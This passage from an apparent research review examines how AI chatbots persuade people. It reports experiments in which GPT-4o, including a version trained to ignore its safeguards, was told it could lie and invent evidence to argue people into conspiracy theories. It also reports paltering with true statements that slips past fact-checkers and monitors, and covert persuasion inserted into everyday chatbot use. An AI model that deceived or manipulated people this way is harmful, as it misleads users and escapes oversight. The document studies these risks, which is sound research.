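All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. They became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

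In the earlier conversations, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then made the AI write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This may help explain the meta-analysis's result, since many of its comparisons also limited the AI to a short text. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hölbling and colleagues found no clear difference between single messages and conversations when they compared them directly.

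Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of factual claims it can make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far attitudes moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' ratings fit this account, since restricting the AI took about 12 points each off their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, but only 7 off their sense of being understood.

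A comparison of 13 groups shows only a correlation, and human persuaders who knew more facts may have been better in other ways too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) offers stronger evidence because it randomly assigned the AI's instructions and compared how many claims each one produced. Instructions to supply information were the most persuasive. However, an instruction that produces more claims may also change the quality of those claims or the tone of the conversation.

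Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

In the petition experiments, facts about the issue were the least effective way to win signatures. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to explain concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, people donated 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than when professional fundraisers asked them. When people are asked to act, the relevant facts may be those about what the action would accomplish.

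### Why shorter replies mattered in one study and not the other

Keeping its replies short did not make the AI less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories, but it erased the AI's lead over debaters when it argued about policy. The restricted AI still matched the debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, so it kept roughly 70% of its influence. The two studies also restricted the AI to very different degrees.

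| | Short replies to conspiracy believers | Restricted AI on policy |
|---|---|---|
| What participants rated | Belief in their own theory | Agreement with a proposal |
| Words per AI message | About 409, cut to 196 | 294, cut to 55 |
| Claims per conversation | 26, cut to 18 | About 37, cut to about 12 |
| Added delay per message | None | About 92 seconds |
| Change in the AI's effect | 2.7 points larger (1.5 smaller to 6.9 larger) | 4.2 points smaller (2.8 to 5.5 smaller) |
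| Difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.8 points | About 2 points |

The "short" replies to conspiracy believers were more than three times as long as the restricted AI's replies and contained two thirds of the usual number of claims. The studies counted claims differently, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the proportions are informative.

Suppose persuasion depends on the number of claims, and each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and was worth 4.2 points in the policy study, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. Going from 18 claims to 26 is a little over half a doubling, so cutting the replies to conspiracy believers should have cost

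2.6 × 0.57 ≈ 1.5 points.

The conspiracy study had almost no chance of detecting such a small loss. However, its interval only just includes a loss of this size, and its best estimate is that short replies worked slightly better. Low statistical power and a milder restriction can explain why the two results differ, but there may also be a real difference between the topics.

Such a difference would make sense because a conspiracy theory often depends on a few supposed anomalies. Explaining the one that convinced someone may produce most of the change in belief, and further facts would then add little. A policy involves costs, benefits and values, and no single fact settles whether it is a good idea, so each additional consideration may sway someone a little further. Neither study varied the number of claims for both kinds of subject, so this remains a guess.

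The restricted AI was also slower, and participants enjoyed talking to it less. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore reflect the tedium of waiting a minute and a half for each short message.

The number of claims also doesn't explain why coached debaters tied with the restricted AI in the policy study. Coaching raised the debaters' average from about three checkable claims per conversation to fewer than five, while the AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept a lead of several points. Either the debaters chose better claims or made up for the missing facts in some other way, or many of the AI's extra claims did little to persuade.

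Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add to the case, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people could take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The second reason fits the success of short, tailored rebuttals to conspiracy theories. If the third is right, an AI could persuade people with a long list of poor arguments.

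## Truth advantage: whether AI argues people into falsehoods as easily

An AI that persuades by making many claims could do so for either side of a question. In experiments so far, AI models allowed to lie have argued unsure people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as out of them. True claims did better mainly when listeners were already confident about the subject, or when the AI was told to use only accurate information.

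### Why truth might be expected to win

Someone arguing for a true claim can draw on records, measurements and independent witnesses that agree with each other, while someone arguing for a false one has to rely on coincidences or invented evidence. Each invention may contradict something the listener knows. If listeners notice the contradictions and discount weak arguments, the honest persuader should win more often than an equally skilled dishonest one.

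Scott Alexander made a well-known version of this argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a Slate Star Codex essay replying to an article by Tim Harford about people's resistance to facts. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, he calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of "the good guys". Alexander limited the claim to ideal conditions, such as everyone being charitable, and conceded that these conditions may never occur in real life.

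The argument also holds only if listeners can check claims as they hear them. An invented statistic is as persuasive as a real one to somebody who can't tell them apart. A human liar has to work to invent evidence and may worry about getting caught, but a language model can make up a plausible study or quotation in seconds, in a private chat where nobody else will object. In AI debate, an opponent can point out the lie, but the AI in the experiments below had no opponent.

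The size of the truth advantage is the difference between two effects on belief in a false claim:

truth advantage = fall in belief after arguments against the claim − rise in belief after arguments for it.

A positive number means that the truth was easier to argue for, and zero means that the AI was equally persuasive in both directions.

### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how much AI could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the first three experiments kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 points. Belief therefore had about as much room to rise as to fall, unlike in the debunking experiments, where believers started at about 80. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a dialogue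 in which the AI argued against the theory (debunking) and half to one in which it argued for the theory (bunking).

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to ignore most of its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, so the truth advantage was

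12.1 − 13.6 = −1.5 points,

which is close to zero. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o with nearly the same instructions and again found similar effects in both directions. OpenAI's standard safeguards did nothing to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

These experiments had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so they can't show how much of each change was due to the arguments. Participants' wish to please the researchers would probably exaggerate both effects, but it seems unlikely to hide a large truth advantage.

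Participants did not seem to notice that the case for the conspiracy theory was less accurate. Another AI system with web search rated the truth of each factual claim from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, claims averaged 79 for debunking and 70 for bunking, and about 20% of the bunking claims scored below 40, twice the share for debunking. Yet in the experiments with GPT-4o, participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory. In the second experiment, they rated it about equally biased in both roles, and their trust in AI rose more after bunking.

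The bunking AI may have partly deserved its higher rating for informativeness, because people who are unsure about a theory may have heard the official account often but the detailed case for the theory only rarely. But if weak arguments were easy to recognize, the bunking AI should have impressed participants less.

Some of the theories may also have been true. Participants chose their own, and the topics included the origin of COVID-19. Experts disagree about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory. Treating a true theory as false would make the measured truth advantage smaller than the real one. Quiz questions avoid this problem because the researchers know the answers.

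### Questions with known answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice questions. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned a persuader to steer the quiz taker toward the right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful and were not allowed to search the web.

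| Persuader | Chose the right answer when steered toward it | Chose the wrong answer when steered toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

These figures look like a large truth advantage, but they include people who would have given the same answer without any advice. Suppose a% of people would answer correctly on their own. Claude's truthful arguments then raised the share of correct answers from a to 88.6, and its deceptive arguments lowered it from a to 54.3. The two effects are equal when

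88.6 − a = a − 54.3, so a ≈ 71.

Truthful persuasion had the larger effect if fewer than 71% of people would have been right on their own, and deceptive persuasion did if more would have been. The raw percentages therefore cannot establish a truth advantage. Switching the AI from deceptive to truthful persuasion raised the share of correct answers by 34 percentage points. Quiz takers were significantly more accurate than people who took the quiz alone when Claude was truthful, and significantly less accurate when it was deceptive.

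Claude also outperformed human persuaders by more when arguing for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3 points). People already chose the right answer 85% of the time when a human recommended it, which left Claude little room to do better, so its larger lead on wrong answers may not mean that AI is especially good at deception.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests this more directly. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which the student had little confidence (about 22% on average), and the AI always disagreed with the student's answer.

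On these questions, the researchers found no truth advantage. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded students 76% of the time when its answer was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain. The students were no more accurate after these conversations than before.

The result was different on questions that students had answered with great confidence. In the first conversation, before students had seen how reliable the AI was, the AI won over 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This 27-percentage-point gap, pooled from two experiments, is unlikely to be due to chance.

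The two percentages, however, describe different kinds of people. Students who disagreed with a correct AI must have been confidently wrong, while those who disagreed with an incorrect AI must have been confidently right. The students who were right may have been harder to move because they had better reasons for their answer, not because they detected a flaw in the AI's argument. But the researchers found no truth advantage when the AI stated its answer without an argument. This suggests that students who knew something about a question used that knowledge to judge the AI's reasons, as the case for a truth advantage assumes.

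Confidence only partly protected students from being talked out of correct answers. The last question in the third experiment was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of the students in the conversation groups to give up the right answer. Among those who had been told the correct answer after each of the four earlier conversations, the AI succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right in all four and 21% if it had been wrong in all four. Among students who received no such feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

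The students therefore learned whom to trust only when someone told them the answers. The conversations were also short, averaging a little over a minute in the first experiment. People who can take their time or look things up may do better. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know and won't soon find out, such as whether a diet will help them in ten years.

### An instruction to argue truthfully

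Listeners may have trouble checking an AI's claims, but its instructions can make those claims more accurate. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to be as persuasive as possible "without lying or inventing evidence", both when bunking and when debunking.

| Instructions | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | Average accuracy of claims (bunking, debunking) |
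|---|---|---|---|
| May lie (first experiment) | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 70, 79 |
| Must be truthful (third experiment) | About 5 points | About 11 points | 90, 91 |

The instruction removed more than half of the bunking effect but had little effect on debunking, leaving a truth advantage of about 6 points. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, but that difference probably doesn't explain the change, because the ordinary version was also about equally persuasive in both directions when it was allowed to lie.

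Part of this advantage arose because the AI sometimes failed to argue for the theory. This happened in about 15% of the bunking conversations, and belief in those fell by 14.4 points. When the researchers read 60 such conversations, they found that the AI had often started by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. For the overall average to be a rise of about 5 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the remaining 85%:

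0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 14 ≈ 5.

The researchers also compared bunking and debunking for only the theories that the AI was willing to argue both for and against. For these theories, the truth advantage was 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), so about half of the overall advantage seems to come from the AI's failure to argue for some falsehoods. The other half reflects how persuasive truthful arguments for each side were, and it could be very small.

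Accuracy in the bunking conversations rose from 77 with the ordinary GPT-4o to 90 when the instructions ruled out lying, so the model must have been able to avoid many of the false claims it made in the earlier experiments.

### Misleading people with true statements

Bunking raised belief even with the truthfulness instruction. The bunking and debunking AIs made claims of nearly equal accuracy and moved people in opposite directions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with statements that are each true.

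Suppose an AI is trying to convince someone that the American government organised the attacks of September 11, 2001. It could mention that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks and blaming Cuba, and that a third skyscraper at the World Trade Center collapsed although no plane had hit it. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker who checked each statement separately would pass them. Together, however, they suggest a government that plans attacks on its own people and demolishes buildings. The AI would leave out that President Kennedy's administration rejected the 1962 proposal, and that fires had burned in the third building for hours before it fell.

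Even when the AI was allowed to lie, it could palter, or mislead people with true statements. In all three experiments, most of the claims in the bunking conversations were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The researchers did not randomly assign people to more or less accurate conversations, so belief may have risen partly because the theories in that quarter had more real evidence behind them. The results still make it unlikely that the AI succeeded mainly by lying outright.

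This limits what human fact-checkers and software that monitors an AI's output can achieve. To catch paltering, a checker has to know what the AI left out and judge whether it would have changed the conclusion. That is much harder than checking a date, and a listener who is unsure about the subject would struggle to do it. People can ask a chatbot for the best evidence against what it just told them, but an AI instructed to persuade may palter in that answer too.

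### Whether more persuasive AI is less accurate

A company or campaign that makes an AI as persuasive as possible may also make it less accurate. This is a more ordinary danger than a developer instructing a public chatbot to promote conspiracy theories, which few would do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* examined this danger in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. An AI with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84).

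The experiments can't measure a truth advantage because policy opinions have no correct answer, but they can show whether the methods that made an AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, though several methods that increased persuasion lowered this share.

| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
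|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had been highly persuasive | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the AI to use fabricated information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The second and third rows describe Llama models, which Meta develops and lets others download and modify. The fourth row compares two instructions to the largest of these models, one to argue with information and one to argue with fabricated information.

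The instruction to supply information was the most persuasive. Under it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. These averages imply roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it. Since the model made more true claims as well as more false ones, its greater persuasiveness need not have come from the falsehoods.

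Two other findings suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling the AI to fabricate also did not make it more persuasive. This finding is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show what would happen if an AI lied freely.

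More persuasive models were not always less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same additional training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell when people pushed a given model to persuade, or to produce more information than it could get right. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

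The experiments did not test whether a truthfulness instruction would have prevented this. When the AI was debunking conspiracy theories, the instruction barely reduced its persuasiveness, presumably because it already had enough accurate evidence. A campaign that relied on shaky claims might lose more persuasiveness under the instruction, and would have less reason to adopt it.

### Large changes of mind, corrections and social media posts

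In the first experiments, debunking and bunking had about equal average effects, but debunking produced more very large changes in belief. Bunking must therefore have produced more moderate changes or fewer changes in the wrong direction. Debunking may produce more very large changes because explaining a single anomaly can refute a theory, whereas accumulated hints can make a theory seem more likely but rarely prove it.

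Nobody knows whether a false belief that an AI has talked someone into lasts as long as a correction does. The researchers immediately corrected the participants whom the AI had argued toward a falsehood, so they could not measure the effect again two months later, as researchers did in the 2024 debunking study.

The corrections worked very well. After the second conversation, people whom the AI had argued toward a conspiracy theory typically believed it less than they had at the start of the study. But the correction had advantages that the first conversation lacked, so this result may not mean that truth wins when people hear both sides. Before the correction, participants read that the first AI might have misled them, and they had to answer questions showing that they understood this. The correcting AI spoke last, could see the whole first conversation and the first AI's instructions,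 and was instructed to rebut every false point.

Learning that they were deceived might lower people's belief even without new evidence. The study had no group that received only the warning, and none that heard the debunking case before the bunking case. It therefore shows that researchers can undo the harm by both revealing the deception and answering it in detail. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never receive such a warning.

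The clearest asymmetry was in the mock social media posts from the fourth experiment. Bunking had little effect on these posts, unlike debunking, even though both had changed people's beliefs. People may need more confidence to share a suspicion with friends who might laugh than to hold it privately. If real posts follow the same pattern, people would spread an AI's falsehoods less than its corrections.

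Because the posts were unpublished, however, participants risked no embarrassment and could gain no approval. In a group where most people believe the theory, people might win approval by posting in its favour and face ridicule for posting against it. A false belief can also do harm without being shared, for example when it leads somebody to refuse a vaccine.

### What decides the direction

The AI's instructions had the greatest influence on which way people moved. The same model, talking to similar people about similar theories, raised belief or lowered it according to what the researchers had told it to do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues express the risk as a product:

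P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(person is persuaded, if it does).

Developers can make a model argue for falsehoods less often by training it to refuse. In the fourth experiment, which compared four advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. The truthfulness instruction made the AI argue for falsehoods both less often and less persuasively.

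Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the model. Further training can remove a developer's safeguards, as it did for the version of GPT-4o in the first experiment. Small models can also be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, selecting the most persuasive replies raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

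Evidence affects which way an AI moves people mainly when the AI has to be honest. An AI that must be truthful can run short of material when it argues for a falsehood, while one that is allowed to lie can make material up. But a truthful AI can still mislead people with true statements, so accurate claims do not guarantee an accurate conclusion.

Listeners had some influence when they knew something about the subject. The quiz results from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* give a rough idea of how much. Suppose an AI is as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one, and an onlooker learns only that it has changed a student's mind. If the student had been confident, the AI would have succeeded 84% of the time when right and 57% when wrong, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it was right is

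84 ÷ (84 + 57) ≈ 60%.

If the student had been unsure, the figures of 76% and 82% from the first experiment would put the chance that the AI was right at about 48%, no better than a coin toss. An unsure person's change of mind is therefore almost no evidence that the AI was right, unless the onlooker also knows the AI's instructions or can check its claims.

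## Exhaustion: general distrust, fatigue and dependence

Someone who cannot tell an AI's good arguments from its bad ones may decide to ignore both. Exhaustion covers several reactions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot argues with a man about vaccines every week. He might start to doubt true statements about medicine as well as false ones. He might get tired and stop taking in the replies, or avoid the chatbot and the company behind it. Or he might become dependent, which is almost the opposite of becoming distrustful. He would keep listening but leave all the checking to the chatbot, and be no better at judging the next claim by himself.

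Fact-checks and similar measures make some people slightly more doubtful of true claims, at least briefly. People also say they would avoid campaigns that use AI to contact them. The evidence for dependence comes from one small study, and researchers have barely tested fatigue.

### The case for ignoring good arguments

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends ignoring arguments as a reasonable policy. He describes a friend in business who complained that he could not find people with "the basic skill of believing arguments", which means accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unwelcome. Alexander thinks most people are wise to lack this skill. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's drastically different chronology of the ancient world, he found it convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then Velikovsky's replies to them. He concluded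 that a skilled arguer could persuade him of almost anything in a field he didn't know, so he would do better to ignore the arguments and accept what most experts believe.

Bayes' rule supports this reasoning if the premise is true. A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if people are more likely to hear it when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If they are equally likely to hear it either way, it should not change their minds.

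The quiz experiments partly support the premise. Unsure students found the AI's wrong answers about as convincing as its right ones, but confident students' reactions to its arguments gave some indication of whether it was right.

But even if true and false arguments are equally convincing, people need not ignore both, because it also matters how often a source argues for each. Suppose a chatbot argues for the right answer to 90 questions out of 100 and for the wrong answer to the other 10, and persuades a listener 80% of the time in either case. The listener will accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers they accept will be right. An owner who wanted to mislead people could reverse the proportions. It is therefore sensible to choose sources carefully, as Alexander does by deferring to experts. But it is hard to know a source's record, and the students learned it only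 when someone told them the right answers.

The policy also makes more sense for ancient history than for claims people can check themselves, such as whether a bill contains an error.

Few people seem to follow it strictly. Costello and colleagues reanalysed data from 623 participants in the first 2024 debunking experiment, whose open-mindedness was later measured by having them rate statements such as the claim that what you believe to be true is more important than evidence against it. Among people one standard deviation less open-minded than average, the debunking dialogue still lowered belief by about 12 points more than the control dialogue. The effect grew by 3.7 points for each additional standard deviation of open-mindedness.

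### Distrust that spreads to true claims

People can become too sceptical without deciding to ignore arguments. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested whether common measures against misinformation make people too sceptical. They studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which contained fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these posts. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two invented false statements and three true ones from 1 to 4. The table shows the American results.

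| Posts | Change in belief in false statements | Change in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stressed the claim itself | −0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | Not significant | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
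| News coverage that added that misinformation is uncommon | −0.27 | −0.13 |

In Poland, the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false statements by 0.21 and 0.29 points, and four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true statements by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

The researchers also measured discernment, the difference between people's ratings of true and false statements. Only the two fact-checks improved it, and only in the United States. In Poland, the news coverage without context made it worse. Trust in institutions such as science and journalism hardly changed, so the posts did not create general distrust. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the beneficial ones.

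A fact-check that improves discernment can still do harm if people meet far more true claims than false ones. The American fact-check that stressed who made the claim lowered belief by 0.352 points for false statements and 0.106 for true ones. If a share t of the claims a person reads are true, the harm exceeds the benefit when

0.106 × t > 0.352 × (1 − t), or t > 77%.

Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see much more reliable news than misinformation, so this threshold may often be passed. The calculation assumes that the doubt spreads equally to every claim and that all mistakes matter equally, but mistakes about vaccines, for example, matter more than most.

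None of these posts came from a chatbot, and all of them warned people about falsehoods without confirming anything true. A chatbot can also confirm true claims. In the experiments by He and colleagues, people's trust in true headlines rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a fact-checking chatbot correctly called them true. The 2024 debunking study also tested whether distrust spread, but too few of its participants had named a real conspiracy for the result to be conclusive.

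### Warnings about persuasive AI

Warning people that an AI may manipulate them could protect them from misleading arguments, but it could also make them resist accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing policy or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

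The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Telling them which side the AI would argue for made no further difference. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not a significant effect, so the warning did not simply make people distrust AI.

The true reduction may be larger than 48%, because some of the measured change in views may be regression to the mean. Without a warning, views moved an average of 8.4 points in the AI's direction, but the AI usually argued against the person's starting view, and the experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

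Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on accurate corrections of factual errors. Two other experiments used different warnings before an AI tried to correct people. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT favoured the other party. They gave others an even-handed caution that AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts, and that people should treat it as a helpful tool instead of a definitive source. Costello and colleagues told some conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds.

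| Message before the conversation | What the AI argued for | Share of the AI's effect lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can manipulate and be selective (Orchinik and Rand) | Political views the participant mostly did not hold | 48% (37% to 60%) |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party, strongest version (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | The view of most academic economists | 28% (16% to 40%) |
| AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | The view of most academic economists | 2% (17% lost to 12% gained) |
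| The AI will try to change your mind (Costello and colleagues) | The case against a conspiracy theory | 16% (56% lost to 23% gained) |

For the even-handed caution and the disclosed intent, each percentage is the difference between the groups divided by the average fall in belief without a warning.

The results for the manipulation warning and the disclosed intent look contradictory, but they may be compatible. A 48% cut to the standard debunking effect of 10.9 points would be a loss of 5.2 points. Disclosing the AI's intent reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval that reached 6.1, so a loss of 5.2 points is possible but unlikely. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that the disclosed version kept at least half the effect. A cut of 37%, the low end of the interval for the manipulation warning, would be a loss of 4 points, which is more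 consistent with the debunking result.

The messages also differed in what they suggested about the AI. Participants in the debunking study read that the AI would try to change their minds, which does not imply dishonesty, while the manipulation warning gave people reason to doubt its honesty. The even-handed caution mentioned bias without suggesting a motive, and its interval rules out anything close to a halving of the effect. Accurate arguments therefore seem to remain persuasive after a general reminder that AI is fallible, but become less persuasive when people suspect the AI of working for the other side. It is unknown whether the manipulation warning would weaken accurate arguments by as much as half.

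Longer training could have the same drawback. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 American participants played the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked for a donation to a real charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered people toward a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, but the groups were too small to show whether people resisted the improper request more than the others.

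### Fatigue from repeated argument

Fatigue is the least tested form of exhaustion. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning people to see many or few AI rebuttals, then giving everyone the same new rebuttal and comparing its effect on the two groups. The closest experiments don't fully do this.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, one open conversation about the policy moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden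 arguments grew over time. The third of users whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

Although people who were tired of an argument might respond like this, these users had seen little of it. On average, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only two or three of each user's conversations over eight weeks, typically in about 54 words, and 40% of users never encountered it. The researchers also gave the open conversation only to people who had used the ordinary chatbot, so they could not test whether the earlier arguments had weakened the effect of a later one.

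A smaller study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), exposed people to more argument. Participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. GPT-4o, which could search the web, then discussed each item with them and argued for the right answer if they were wrong. Participants had four of these conversations in each of three sessions over four weeks. The conversations raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third, so there was no sign that they stopped working. But 28 of the 105 people who began the study dropped out, and those most tired of the conversations may have been the most likely to leave. The conversations also covered new headlines each time, which is less tiring than hearing the same belief attacked repeatedly.

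*Just the Facts* provides indirect evidence about fatigue. Believers who had often heard counterarguments changed their minds about as much as the others. For each additional standard deviation of earlier exposure, the AI's effect was 0.7 points smaller (interval from 3.5 points smaller to 2.1 larger). But participants were recalling arguments from before the study, and anyone sick of arguing about a theory might have named a different one.

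### Avoiding the sender

People can also avoid an argument before hearing any of it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact people like them. The researchers varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Participants gave ratings on 7-point scales.

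| Outcome | Chatbot instead of human (US, UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38, +0.50 | +0.42, +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55, +0.48 | +0.38, +0.40 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02, −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant), −0.23 |

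People disliked the idea of a chatbot contacting them but were as willing to talk to it as to a human, possibly because a chatbot makes political disagreement less awkward. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably than others to the chatbot, relative to a human. The American result pointed the same way but was not significant. The two penalties did not reinforce each other. Nobody in the experiment was actually contacted, so the results reflect what people expect to do and how they judge the practice.

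Velez and colleagues observed real chatbot use over eight weeks. People whose chatbot slipped in political arguments found it slightly more biased than people with the ordinary version did, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it after the study. But both groups sent about the same number of messages during the study. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which would have discouraged participants from leaving.

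People can avoid AI rebuttals without being fatigued. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the participants who argued back more after the strongest warning were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). They had the energy to argue but did not want to do so again with a source they thought was biased.

### Relying on the AI

Rani and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether conversations with AI teach people to recognise misinformation. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with the AI, and then judged new items without it. If they were learning, their unaided judgments should have improved over the four weeks.

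Accuracy on the new items after the conversations was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the AI that day, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Neither measure shows any learning. A rebuttal can correct a belief for months, as in the 2024 debunking study, without making the person better at judging other claims.

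It is less clear that using the AI made people worse. Every participant used it, so the researchers could not compare them with people who judged headlines for a month without help. Boredom or harder items in later sessions might have lowered everyone's accuracy. If such causes produced the 6.8-point fall at the start of sessions, 8.5 points of the later fall would remain unexplained. That difference has a margin of error of about 12 points if the two estimates are independent, so it could be due to chance. Participants may also have been tired, because they judged the new items last in a 40-minute session.

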